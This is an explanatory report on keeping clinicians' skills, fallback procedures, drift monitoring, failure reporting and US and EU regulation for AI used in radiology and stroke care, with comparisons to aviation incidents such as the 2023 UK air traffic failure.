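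**Scheduled work without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for AI in medicine. The Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated between days with and without AI, but unaided detection fell only among the Polish doctors. Regular unaided work therefore doesn't guarantee that doctors keep their skills, although they might lose more without it.

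This practice also puts patients at risk. If the Veterans system did a tenth of its 240,000 yearly colonoscopies without AI, doctors would find an adenoma in nearly 1,200 fewer of them, assuming the 4.9-percentage-point gain from AI holds. Where AI improves detection that much, hospitals should look for ways for doctors to practice without live patients.

**Simulators.** Pilots can make mistakes in a simulator without hurting anyone, and can practise emergencies they may never meet. Radiologists can practise in much the same way on stored scans with known diagnoses, at far lower cost. Colonoscopy is harder to simulate because doctors have to steer the instrument to see any growths.

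The weakness of emergency training is that trainees know what is coming. In 2013 Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots handled familiar emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. Bainbridge argued that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. For radiologists, this means mixing routine and difficult scans without announcing which disease the session covers.

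**Planted errors.** Researchers plant errors to measure whether people notice them, and a hospital could do the same with stored cases. There is little evidence that this makes staff more watchful in daily work. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An error planted during patient care could also reach a patient. It is safer to plant errors in training sessions and tell staff straight afterwards which ones they missed.

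Warnings about doubtful answers have better evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

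That is a useful gain, but the test was probably too easy for the traffic light. The researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models often make it too, so the light could be green for a wrong answer. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light might then be even less likely to question that answer.

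**Checks of unassisted performance** do not preserve skill, but without them a hospital cannot know whether the other remedies work. Checking through results from routine procedures is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and 820 after. A doctor who did ten a week would take more than a year and a half to complete each set. Departments can pool their doctors' results, but the average may hide a sharp decline in one doctor's skill.

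Stored scans make it much quicker to test whether radiologists' unaided skill changes after AI is introduced, as they do for checking the software. A radiologist can read about 200 scans of known cancers, then a similar set after she has been using the AI. Both sets should also include healthy scans, because otherwise she could score perfectly by calling every scan cancer. The hospital has to collect the first results before she starts seeing the AI's answers, for example during silent running.

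## Preparing to work while the AI is unavailable or untrusted

A radiologist who reads scans well without AI can still lose half an hour when it fails if nobody tells her that it is down or which scan to open first. Hospitals and aviation authorities therefore need a fallback procedure that staff have on paper and have practised. How much the fallback must do depends on whether the service can safely stop.

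### Services that can pause and services that cannot

Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping it is safe, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. A breast screening programme can pause, because the women it invites usually have no symptoms and a few days' delay rarely matters. An aircraft in flight needs its crew, and usually a controller, until it lands. A stroke service can't pause either, because when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, tissue keeps dying until doctors reopen the artery.

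Even screening can't pause for long. Straw and colleagues describe an American breast unit that could not read its screening mammograms during a cyberattack and missed the 30-day legal limit for giving women their results. A patient halfway through radiotherapy is not an emergency but can't wait long either, because tumour cells can regrow during a gap in treatment.

One service can include both urgent work and work that can be delayed. When its computers fail, air traffic control relies on the fact that aircraft on the ground can wait, unlike those in the air.

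### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for UK controllers received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. This was conventional software with no learned component. The route passed a point in North Dakota with the code DVL, which is also the code for Deauville in France. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. Its designers had made it shut down in such cases so that controllers would not receive bad data. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so it also shut down, all within about 20 seconds.

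Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 800 the software handled at busy times. Controllers still had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff therefore mainly typed in updates for flights already in the air, and managers limited how many other flights could take off.

| Local time | Flights allowed per hour |
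|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | Managers begin to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | No limits |

The limits applied only to departures from Europe and nearby countries. Managers could not hold back aircraft that were already flying or coming from further away, so they had to leave room for them.

The fallback protected safety, and the inquiry heard of no safety incidents caused by the failure. But the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, often for several days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

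Much of the delay came from the response. According to an investigation by NATS, which runs the system, automatic processing stopped at 08:32. Engineers restarted the software several times, but the faulty plan was still first in the queue and shut it down each time. One specialist was on call at home and reached the site at 11:47. Nobody contacted the manufacturer until 12:39, and its engineers had found a way to isolate the plan by 12:58.

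### Declaring the AI unusable

NATS made decisions jointly, and the inquiry listed the lack of a single person in charge as one reason the fault took so long to fix. A hospital should give one role on every shift, such as the duty radiologist, the authority to declare an AI system unusable without first proving that it is faulty. Switching it off by mistake usually slows work for some hours, while leaving a faulty system on can harm patients whom nobody will identify for months. Switching it back on should require more people and more evidence than switching it off.

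The plan should also set deadlines for calling in help, such as contacting the supplier after 30 minutes. NATS staff followed their escalation procedure correctly, but it set no deadline for contacting the manufacturer.

Staff then need to hear about it. In a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), the radiologist Ellen Sun recommended structured messages that give instructions to the people affected. A useful message would cover what is off, since when, what to do instead and when the next update will come. It should also reach people early. Airlines and airports told the UK inquiry that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare, even if the problem had then gone away. NATS worried that such warnings could themselves cause disruption. That is a fair concern when an airline might cancel flights, but less so in a hospital, where a warning mostly makes people check more carefully.

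Staff need a way to get messages and instructions that doesn't depend on the system that has failed. When ransomware hit Ireland's public health service in May 2021, radiology departments lost email and phones as well as images. "We had no plans at all," Niall Sheehy, who leads the national imaging system, said at a conference session reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *When systems go down* (2026). Some departments had disaster plans, but they were stored on shared drives that nobody could open. A printed kit with forms, phone numbers and instructions would have cost very little.

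### Working by hand

The replacement for an AI function is often an older routine that staff no longer use. If the software that normally alerts the stroke team cannot be used, a radiographer can telephone a radiologist as soon as a scan ends. Sun also advises keeping a central log of each examination, who read it, any critical findings and when the ordering doctor was told about them. Without the log, a result given over the phone can easily be lost.

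What staff need depends on how long the routine has to last. They can remember a dozen cases for an hour, but they need paper forms for a day and a filing system for a month. Sun cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology computer failures lasted 12 hours or more, and *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* mentions a hospital that had no electronic records for a month.

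Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, interviewed 36 Irish health workers in groups about the 2021 attack. Many staff had never kept records on paper, so experienced colleagues had to train them while treating patients. Backups held basic patient data for only the previous 7 to 15 days. The radiotherapy department could not tell patients to stay at home, because the appointment list was on the computer system. Doctors reconstructed some high-dose treatments from memory, and one participant still woke at four in the morning thinking about those decisions.

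The participants' accounts show what a fallback needs but not how common such problems were, because the researchers invited people from the services the attack had affected most. A daily printed list of the next two weeks' patients, with phone numbers and current treatment, would have solved several of the problems, though the hospital would have to keep the printout secure.

### Deciding who goes first and who waits

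The most urgent patients are those for whom minutes matter, such as people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries. Patients who depend on continuing treatment and could decline quickly without it come next. Straw and colleagues cite a cancer service that, during an attack, ranked its chemotherapy patients by threatened organ damage and worsening pain. Routine screening can usually go last.

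Staff have to sort patients again after the first assessment. At the same conference session as Sheehy, the radiologist Elizabeth Dick described a breathless patient whose first chest X-ray was normal. Staff put the patient in a corridor for observation, and two hours later a lung had partly collapsed.

English hospitals reduced their volume during the 2017 WannaCry attack, when ransomware locked 34 hospital trusts out of their systems on a Friday. A researcher stopped it from spreading that evening, but the disruption lasted about a week. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national records to compare the infected trusts with the others.

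| Activity at infected trusts | Change during the week |
|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 4% fewer |
| Planned admissions | 9% fewer |
| Emergency department visits | 6% fewer |
| Outpatient appointments | About 13,500 cancelled |

Almost all of the drop in planned admissions came from patients who would have gone home the same day. Hospitals seem to have protected their sickest patients by postponing the others, much as air traffic managers held aircraft on the ground. But at least 139 of the cancelled appointments were urgent ones for people with suspected cancer. Five trusts also diverted ambulances, which they could do only because other hospitals still had working computers.

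The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million and found no rise in deaths. This is limited reassurance, because they counted only deaths in emergency departments. Trusts average about 0.3 such deaths a day, and the plausible range for the effect was 0.1 either way, so a rise of a third could have gone undetected. Harm from a cancelled cancer appointment would also appear much later and outside emergency departments.

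### When the AI still runs but nobody trusts it

An outage is obvious to everyone as soon as the screen goes blank. Doubts about software that is still running might start with a radiologist who notices three missed cancers in a fortnight, while the supplier insists that the software is working normally. Scores keep appearing on every scan in the meantime, and staff who have heard about the doubts may still follow the scores because of automation bias.

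Once the duty radiologist has declared the system unusable, the hospital should hide all its output. A warning label would leave each reader to decide how much to discount the score without knowing how wrong it is. Engineers can keep a hidden copy running for the investigation. They also need to save the software version, settings and logs, and ask the supplier not to update anything, because an update could remove the fault before anyone understands it.

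Past results are the larger problem. The hospital has to find every case that the faulty AI may have influenced since the last date the software passed a proper test. It can do this only if it has recorded each case's score, software version and threshold, and what the staff did next.

The screening department in earlier examples sees 500 women a day and gives a second reader only to those with the highest AI scores. If its software last passed a test 15 working days ago, it has scored 7,500 mammograms since. If about 7% of those went to two radiologists, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, roughly 6,960 had only one reader. Rereading them all at 50 an hour would take 139 hours, or about three and a half weeks of one radiologist's time. If the last test had been five working days ago, the review would take 46 hours.

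If the department still has the previous version of the software and that version is sound, it can find the most worrying cases sooner by running the old version on the stored images and picking out the women who should have had a second reader but didn't. There are at most about 540 of them, so one radiologist could read their mammograms in 11 hours. The remaining mammograms can then be read from the highest score to the lowest, since a working version gives very few cancers a low score.

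A small random sample is nearly useless for checking whether the software has missed cancers. If radiologists reread 300 mammograms and find no missed cancer, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the women have one. But screening finds cancer in only about 0.6% of women, so software that had missed every cancer could easily pass.

The people rereading the scans should not see the AI's score or the first reader's opinion. Their set should include some scans from before the fault so that they don't expect errors everywhere. If the fault began with a new scanner, the review can cover that scanner alone. Women whose result changes need a prompt appointment and an honest explanation.

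Errors from a language model are harder to trace because people copy them. The false diabetes diagnosis in London led to a screening invitation, so staff would have had to correct the original summary and also check any letters, referrals and prescriptions that drew on it.

Work done during the fallback should also be reviewed afterward. In DOTmed's *‘Not if, but when’*, one speaker advised radiologists to treat every reading made during an outage as preliminary, because they may lack earlier images or the patient's history.

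### Switching it back on

NATS brought its system back in steps. Engineers isolated the faulty plan, processed a batch of test plans at 13:26 and checked the results before automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Managers then waited almost another hour before they began to ease the limits on flights. The engineers didn't yet know why the plan had caused the failure, but they knew which plan it was and could keep it out. They installed a permanent repair three weeks later.

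A learned component is seldom this easy to repair. If a detector has begun to miss small tumours, there may be no single input to remove, and retraining it on small tumours could make it worse at something else. Before it returns to use, the repaired detector should find the cancers that the faulty version missed and pass the same tests as a new product, including a few days of silent running. Someone at the hospital should approve the restart, because the supplier has a commercial reason to want it soon.

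After an attack, the backup may be no safer than the system it replaces. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* warns that ransomware can infect backups of whole applications, and that security staff may quarantine those backups. It also lists a higher chance of error when radiotherapy restarts, because staff have to merge paper records from the outage with the last computer records.

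Disruption also continues after the software restarts. NATS closed its information line for airlines and airports at 15:00, three hours before the last flight limits ended and days before airlines had recovered. Moore and colleagues describe a radiotherapy team in Ireland that normally worked Monday to Friday but treated patients every weekend for a while to make up for missed sessions. A hospital that sends its staff home as soon as the AI is working again will have nobody to clear the backlog or review the suspect cases.

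### What a stroke service loses without AI triage

Doctors can treat some strokes by thrombectomy, in which they thread a device through an artery, usually from the groin, and pull out the clot. Many hospitals can't do this and have to send the patient to one that can. AI triage software checks the scan for a blocked artery and alerts the team by phone.

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced such software at four Houston hospitals one at a time, in a mostly random order. Among 243 patients, thrombectomy began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival with the AI. Patients who needed a clot-dissolving drug did not get it noticeably faster. The product also let the whole team view the images and exchange messages on their phones, which may explain some of the time saved. An outage would remove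 those features too.

Hospitals that send stroke patients elsewhere for treatment probably lose more time when the AI is unavailable. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, studied 970 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden. For those scanned at a referring hospital, the median time from scan to treatment fell from 120 minutes to 99 after the AI was introduced. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) links AI to patients leaving English referring hospitals 64 minutes sooner. That figure is less reliable because staff didn't use the AI for every patient and may have used it more often in straightforward cases.

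The Swedish researchers found no improvement in how well patients recovered, although quicker treatment generally helps. Radiologists in their region still read every scan, so losing the AI would slow the service but not stop it.

### A 24-hour drill

The four Houston hospitals perform about 380 thrombectomies a year, or roughly one a day. This drill includes four thrombectomy patients because a drill with one would test very little. It uses stored scans, and extra staff play the on-call team so that real patients still have their usual doctors and the AI.

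| | Day (08:00 to 20:00) | Night (20:00 to 08:00) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected strokes | 16 | 8 |
| Patients with a large blocked artery | 2, at the treatment centre | 2, at referring hospitals |
| Radiologists | 2 | 1, and another on call at home |
| Time to read a scan and phone the result | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Preparation matters most for the night shift. *Code Stroke Alert*, a study of 258 patients, found longer waits at night for both scans and their results. Karlsson and colleagues add that on-call staff at referring hospitals may be less experienced at night.

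The organisers start the drill by stopping the alerts without telling anyone. Staff may take a long time to notice, because a triage system that has stopped looks the same as one with nothing to report. A service that averages one alert a day would normally have none on more than a third of days. If staff notice only when a patient has waited too long, the service needs an automatic test scan every hour, with an alarm if the system returns no result.

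At night, the organisers make three scans finish within eight minutes. Only the last patient has a blocked artery, and she also has the worst symptoms.

| Scan ends | Blocked artery | Result if read in order of arrival | Result if the sickest patient goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | No | 02:10 | 02:10 |
| 02:04 | No | 02:20 | 02:30 |
| 02:08 | Yes | 02:30 | 02:20 |

If the scans are read in order of arrival, the patient's result takes 22 minutes. If the radiographer tells the radiologist how severe the patient's symptoms are, the radiologist can read that scan next and the result takes 12 minutes. The AI would have sent an alert in about five minutes. Calling the second radiologist at 02:08 saves only two minutes if she needs ten minutes to log on, since the remaining scan would be finished at 02:28 instead of 02:30.

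The drill succeeds if staff declare the AI unusable within 15 minutes of it stopping, and if the treatment team hears about each of the four blocked arteries within 15 minutes of the scan. The log should also account for all 24 patients. Decisions about the clot-dissolving drug should take no longer than usual, since the AI didn't speed those up in the trial. Average delay is a poor measure of success because 20 quick results for patients without a blockage could hide a dangerous wait for one patient with a blockage.

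Finding all four blockages is weak evidence of how accurately the radiologists read. Radiologists who normally miss one in five would still find all four 41% of the time. Testing accuracy requires a larger set of stored scans, while the drill tests whether the phone calls, handovers and paper forms work. Planners can try out changes on a computer first, as *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* did by sending 12 simulated patients through a hospital that had lost its imaging.

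Drills also reveal faults that a review of written plans would miss. During the UK air traffic failure, the telephone conference system could not handle the number of airlines and airports that needed it, and the inquiry panel thought realistic testing would have exposed this beforehand. An earlier report on a 2014 failure had already criticised the lack of joint planning. The panel recommended that the whole industry rehearse regularly.

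### Paying for protection

Spare staff are the most flexible protection and usually the most expensive. NATS estimated that about 200 extra people, at £10.75 million a year, could restore 80% of its automatic capacity by hand. The inquiry agreed that this was not justified, partly because so much typing would create errors. But the 2023 failure cost at least £75 million, so on cost alone the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented a loss like that every seven years. NATS would have to employ them, although most of the benefit would go to airlines and passengers.

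A hospital can get some of the same protection by training people for more than one job. In an article from the American College of Radiology's *What's Next After Radiology Residency?*, a practice describes how its breast radiologists, who could also read general scans, helped with urgent work during a crisis while routine appointments waited.

**A second supplier** can take over when the first one's service stops, as long as the two don't share the component that failed.

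A locally run model keeps working when the supplier's cloud service or the internet connection fails. If the hospital keeps an older, tested version, it can also protect against a bad update, but not against a flaw that was there from the beginning. Radiology Business' *How radiology groups can contain damage from future cyberattacks* points out that disconnecting from the internet during an attack would stop work in a department that keeps its images in the cloud, but that one central server can also bring down a whole department. The local model therefore needs a direct connection to the scanner, or it will stop whenever the hospital's network does.

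**Mutual aid** agreements between hospitals cost little until someone needs them. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, more than 300 radiologists joined a remote reading service and reported over 20,000 examinations in 48 hours, according to AuntMinnieEurope. But the service started only after local staff had struggled for about four days. Hospitals that agree on logins, image transfer and legal responsibility in advance could start remote reading much sooner.

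Neighbouring hospitals can also take the patients. When ransomware hit the San Diego health system in 2021, stroke alerts at two nearby emergency departments rose from 59 to 103 over four weeks. Dameff and colleagues found that treatment took no longer to start, although only 16 patients received it during the attack.

| Protection for a stroke service | Main cost | Supplier's service is down | AI gives wrong answers | Hospital's network is down |
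|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra radiologist every night | Two or three full-time posts | Works | Works | Works beside the scanner |
| Second supplier | Another contract and more testing | Works unless both share the fault | Works unless both share the flaw | Probably fails |
| Local copy of an older version | A server and technical staff | Works | Works only if a later update caused the fault | Works with a direct link to the scanner |
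| Mutual aid | Agreements and practice | Works if neighbours have spare readers | Works if neighbours have spare readers | Works only by moving patients |

In the drill, an extra radiologist on site would have given the second patient a result at 02:14 instead of 02:30, but would not have sped up the result for the patient with the blocked artery. Phoning the radiologist to say which patient was sickest saved that patient ten minutes and cost nothing. A stroke service whose radiologists already read every scan should therefore practise that phone call and arrange help from neighbouring services before it pays for a second AI. A service that has let the AI replace its night reader doesn't have this cheap option and needs another person ready to read the scans.

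## Monitoring AI in service, reporting failures and withdrawing systems

A fallback is useful only if somebody notices in time that the AI has got worse. Patients' outcomes are the best evidence, but they can take two years to arrive, so a hospital also needs cruder signs that appear within days.

### Watching inputs and outputs

Since October 2024, UK radiation rules have required hospitals to list the software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and similar images, with the version in use and the year they installed it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) suggests adding every other AI device to that list. The College wants each department to make one person responsible for monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director.

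That person has to watch the scanners as well as the AI. At one breast screening site described in the guidance, a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of mammograms the AI flagged, to nearly half. The increase was obvious to staff, and a new threshold fixed it, but a drop in flags would have been much harder to notice. In another case, a supplier updated a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that doctors track over time. Auditors compared scans that both versions had analysed and found that the versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. For about a fifth of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up.

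Some failures do not appear in accuracy figures. In a hypothetical case from the College, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head scans up the queue, but the tool's approval doesn't cover children. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan, assumes the AI will flag it and tells nobody, so a brain bleed is diagnosed several hours late. The AI's measured sensitivity would not change, because the tool was never meant to assess that scan. A hospital should also count the scans that got no valid result.

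Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, propose monitoring that works before anyone knows the diagnosis. It tracks whether the AI's inputs and outputs stay stable, and how far its results have moved from those recorded when the hospital started using it. One measure of this change is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. To calculate it, engineers average the two distributions to get m, add up p × log₂(p/m) across the score bands for each distribution p, and take the mean of the two totals.

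Suppose a department scans 2,500 people a week and sorts the AI's scores into three bands:

| Score | When first installed | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 88% |
| Middle | 15% | 9% |
| High | 5% | 3% |

The divergence is about 0.009. Chance alone would typically produce about 0.0001, so the department can tell within a week that something has changed. Healthier patients would also lower the scores, so the department doesn't yet know whether the AI is wrong.

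This method is good at finding faults that shift everyone's scores, such as those caused by a new scanner that produces darker images. Like a count of alarms, it rarely detects a fault that affects only sick people, because they make up so few of those scanned.

The paper charts weekly divergence for one scanner. Engineers updated the software in week 6, and the divergence crossed the alarm threshold in week 7. In week 8 the team investigated and partly reversed the change. Staff stopped using the triage AI while engineers corrected how the system prepared images for it. Finding the cause mattered because the AI model itself didn't need repair. Staff reinstated the AI after retesting, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10.

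Venugopal and colleagues favour keeping a "human on the loop", which usually means that people supervise the system and respond to alerts instead of checking every result. This saves work, but if nobody reads the scans that the AI clears, monitoring loses the evidence that comes from people disagreeing with those results.

### Disagreement with clinicians

The College recommends tracking how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In its example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of those cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause.

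A small audit is more likely than a large one to show that rise by chance. If the true rate is still 3%, an audit of 50 cases will find four or more disagreements (8%) about 6% of the time, while an audit of 100 cases will find eight or more only about 1% of the time. A department with small audits would therefore investigate quite a few chance rises, but catching a real fault is worth a few hours of rereading scans.

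A fall in disagreement between radiologists and the AI also deserves attention, because it could mean either that the AI has improved or that radiologists have stopped questioning it. The best way to tell which is to check scans that radiologists read before seeing the AI's answer.

### How long outcomes take

Suppose a detector's sensitivity was reliably 90% and has dropped to 80%. A hospital wants a test that would detect such a fall 80% of the time, and would give a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

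n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. With 0.9 and 0.8, this is (0.925/0.1)², or about 85 cases. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the hospital has to screen about 17,000 people to find them.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Cases needed | People screened | Hospital screening 20,000 a year | National programme screening 2 million a year |
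|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 63,000 | 3 years | 12 days |
| 80% | 85 | 17,000 | 10 months | 3 days |
| 70% | 24 | 4,700 | 3 months | 1 day |

These times cover only the screening. To calculate sensitivity, the hospital must also count the cancers the AI missed, some of which are found up to two years later. The single hospital might therefore wait almost three years to confirm a fall to 80%. If it had no reliable earlier figure and had to compare two periods of its own, it would need about 199 cases in each.

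A national programme can use its size to shorten the second wait too. In one month it screens about 167,000 people, of whom 833 have cancer. It misses 83 of them at a sensitivity of 90% and 167 at 80%. If missed cancers surface evenly over two years, and nobody else catches them first, about 10 will surface within three months at 90% sensitivity and 21 at 80%. A rise from 10 to 21 would rarely happen by chance, so the programme could detect the fall in sensitivity about four months after it began. Missed cancers may surface more slowly at first, and detection would then take longer.

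Pooled data can hide a fault at a single hospital. If the detector fails at only one of 100 equal-sized hospitals, national sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.9%. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 140 million screenings, or about 70 years. Pooled data can reveal a bad update that reaches every hospital, but analysts have to break the data down by site, scanner and software version to find a local fault.

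Breaking the data down means running more tests, and each one can give a false alarm. A hospital that tested one product every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With ten products, it should expect six false alarms a year. The first response to an alarm should therefore be quick and easy, such as rerunning stored scans.

A hospital can avoid the wait, but will overestimate the AI's sensitivity, by checking what share of the cancers its radiologists found had also been flagged by the AI. Biopsies confirm most of those cancers within weeks, but radiologists who trust the software will also miss some of the cancers it misses. Suppose they find 90% of the cancers it flags and 60% of the others. When the true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the apparent figure falls only from 93% to 86%, and detecting the drop takes about 27,000 screenings instead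 of 17,000.

### Triggers for warning, restriction and withdrawal

The College leaves thresholds to each hospital and mentions closer monitoring, extra sampling and temporary suspension as possible responses. It is much easier to agree on the thresholds before anything has gone wrong. One possible set for a detector that a hospital tests weekly on 200 stored cancers is:

| Step | Trigger | What changes | Who decides |
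|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An unexplained change in any stored scan's score, or divergence or disagreement outside its usual range | Staff investigate and check extra cases, but patients' care stays the same | The person responsible for monitoring |
| Restriction | Staff trace the problem to one scanner, patient group or type of scan | Staff stop using the AI for those cases | The clinical director, or the duty radiologist out of hours |
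| Withdrawal | The AI finds at least ten fewer of the 200 cancers, or it may have contributed to serious harm that nobody can explain | Staff hide all its output and start the fallback | The duty radiologist, with a review by the clinical director the next day |

The numbers are a judgement, and a hospital with little spare capacity might choose others. A single changed score is enough for a warning because a fixed image model should give the same answer whenever it reads the same scan. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so their triggers need a wider margin. A warning that remains unexplained after a set period, perhaps two weeks, should become a restriction, because otherwise patients could keep relying on the system throughout a long investigation.

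A hospital can withdraw a product only from use on its own patients. The College runs a registry that shows which other British hospitals use the same tool, so staff can warn them directly. A maker can recall the product everywhere, and regulators can order a recall if the maker refuses.

Aviation regulators can ground an entire fleet in a day, but they may not use that power in time, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots. That December, its analysts estimated that without a fix to the aircraft's MCAS software, which was conventional (non-AI) software, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

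### Reporting failures

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers send their reports to NASA instead of the FAA, the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't write rules or impose fines, so it has no decisions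 of its own to defend when it criticises the FAA.

Medicine is much worse than aviation at reporting failures. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth among the year's patient safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. TechTarget (2026) reports that ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated reporting systems and to staff who don't feel safe speaking up. US law doesn't help much. Hospitals have to report deaths linked to a medical device to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries usually only to the maker. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although the near miss before the TWA crash was that kind of event.

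ECRI has run a reporting network for medical technology since 1972 and announced its expansion to AI in August 2026. Anyone working in health care can report a suspected AI error for free and in confidence, including one that staff caught before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues a public warning if it identifies a hazard. In ECRI's survey, the AI tools people encountered most often were scribes (37%), followed by chatbots and decision support built into records (31% each). The network could therefore be most valuable for products that regulators don't review as medical devices.

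ECRI can't compel a supplier to hand over software logs. It also can't protect a doctor from an employer or a court, whereas the FAA can protect a pilot from a fine. England created a national body in 2017, modelled on the one for aviation, to investigate patient safety incidents without assigning blame. An equivalent for serious AI failures would need engineers and access to the version of the model that was running when the failure happened.

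Better reporting wouldn't capture failures that nobody notices. A pilot usually knows about a near miss, but a radiologist may never learn that the AI missed a tumour. Reporting in aviation is also incomplete, as pilots report fewer than one in ten cases of satellite interference. Voluntary reports can reveal that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is.

### What US law requires

The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device before it goes on sale, usually by comparing it with a similar device already on the market. The maker normally has to submit any significant change for a new review. Since 2022, US law has also let makers ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, by submitting a plan that describes the changes, how each will be tested and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can later make a change such as retraining a detector for a new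 type of scanner without another review, as long as it follows the agreed tests.

This arrangement is sensible for software that needs regular updates, and it probably gets improvements to patients sooner. But the tests in the plan might not include a particular hospital's scanners or patients. Hospitals should therefore ask whether a product has such a plan, and get a contractual right to advance notice of each change.

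A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device review. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as the patient's record, and it must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that person independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images therefore still counts as a device, while software that suggests treatments from a patient's record may be exempt.

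In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The argument for this is that padding the list with poor options helps nobody. But the exemption relies on the clinician's review, and in experiments doctors have given up correct answers after reading a language model's advice and its sources. Unlike device makers, makers of exempt software also do not have to report its malfunctions to the FDA, so a hospital that buys it may be the only organisation checking whether it works.

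### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Lawyers still disagree about whether AI scribes qualify, though authorities seem to be moving towards treating them as devices.

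The duties for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on how makers should plan their monitoring, with an optional template.

From August 2028, hospitals will also have to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk AI system, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a woman's missed cancer may surface two years later. A hospital that had deleted its logs after the minimum period couldn't find out what score the AI had given her.

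Older products may avoid the new duties for years. If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This is fair to makers who can't redesign everything at once, but it gives them a reason to put off major improvements. According to Mondaq (2026), it is unclear how the new dates affect systems that public authorities operate, which could matter for public hospitals.

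The Act treats aviation differently:

| | Medical devices | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| How the high-risk requirements apply | Directly, alongside device law | Through aviation rules, whose drafters must take them into account |
| When they apply | From 2 August 2028 | Once the EU writes them into aviation rules |
| Who checks the product | Private testing organisations that governments have approved | Aviation authorities, including EASA |

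The Omnibus kept this division. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the aviation amendments as a technical correction, which added the same duty to seven more articles of aviation law. Aircraft makers therefore need to follow EASA's draft rules for AI most closely.

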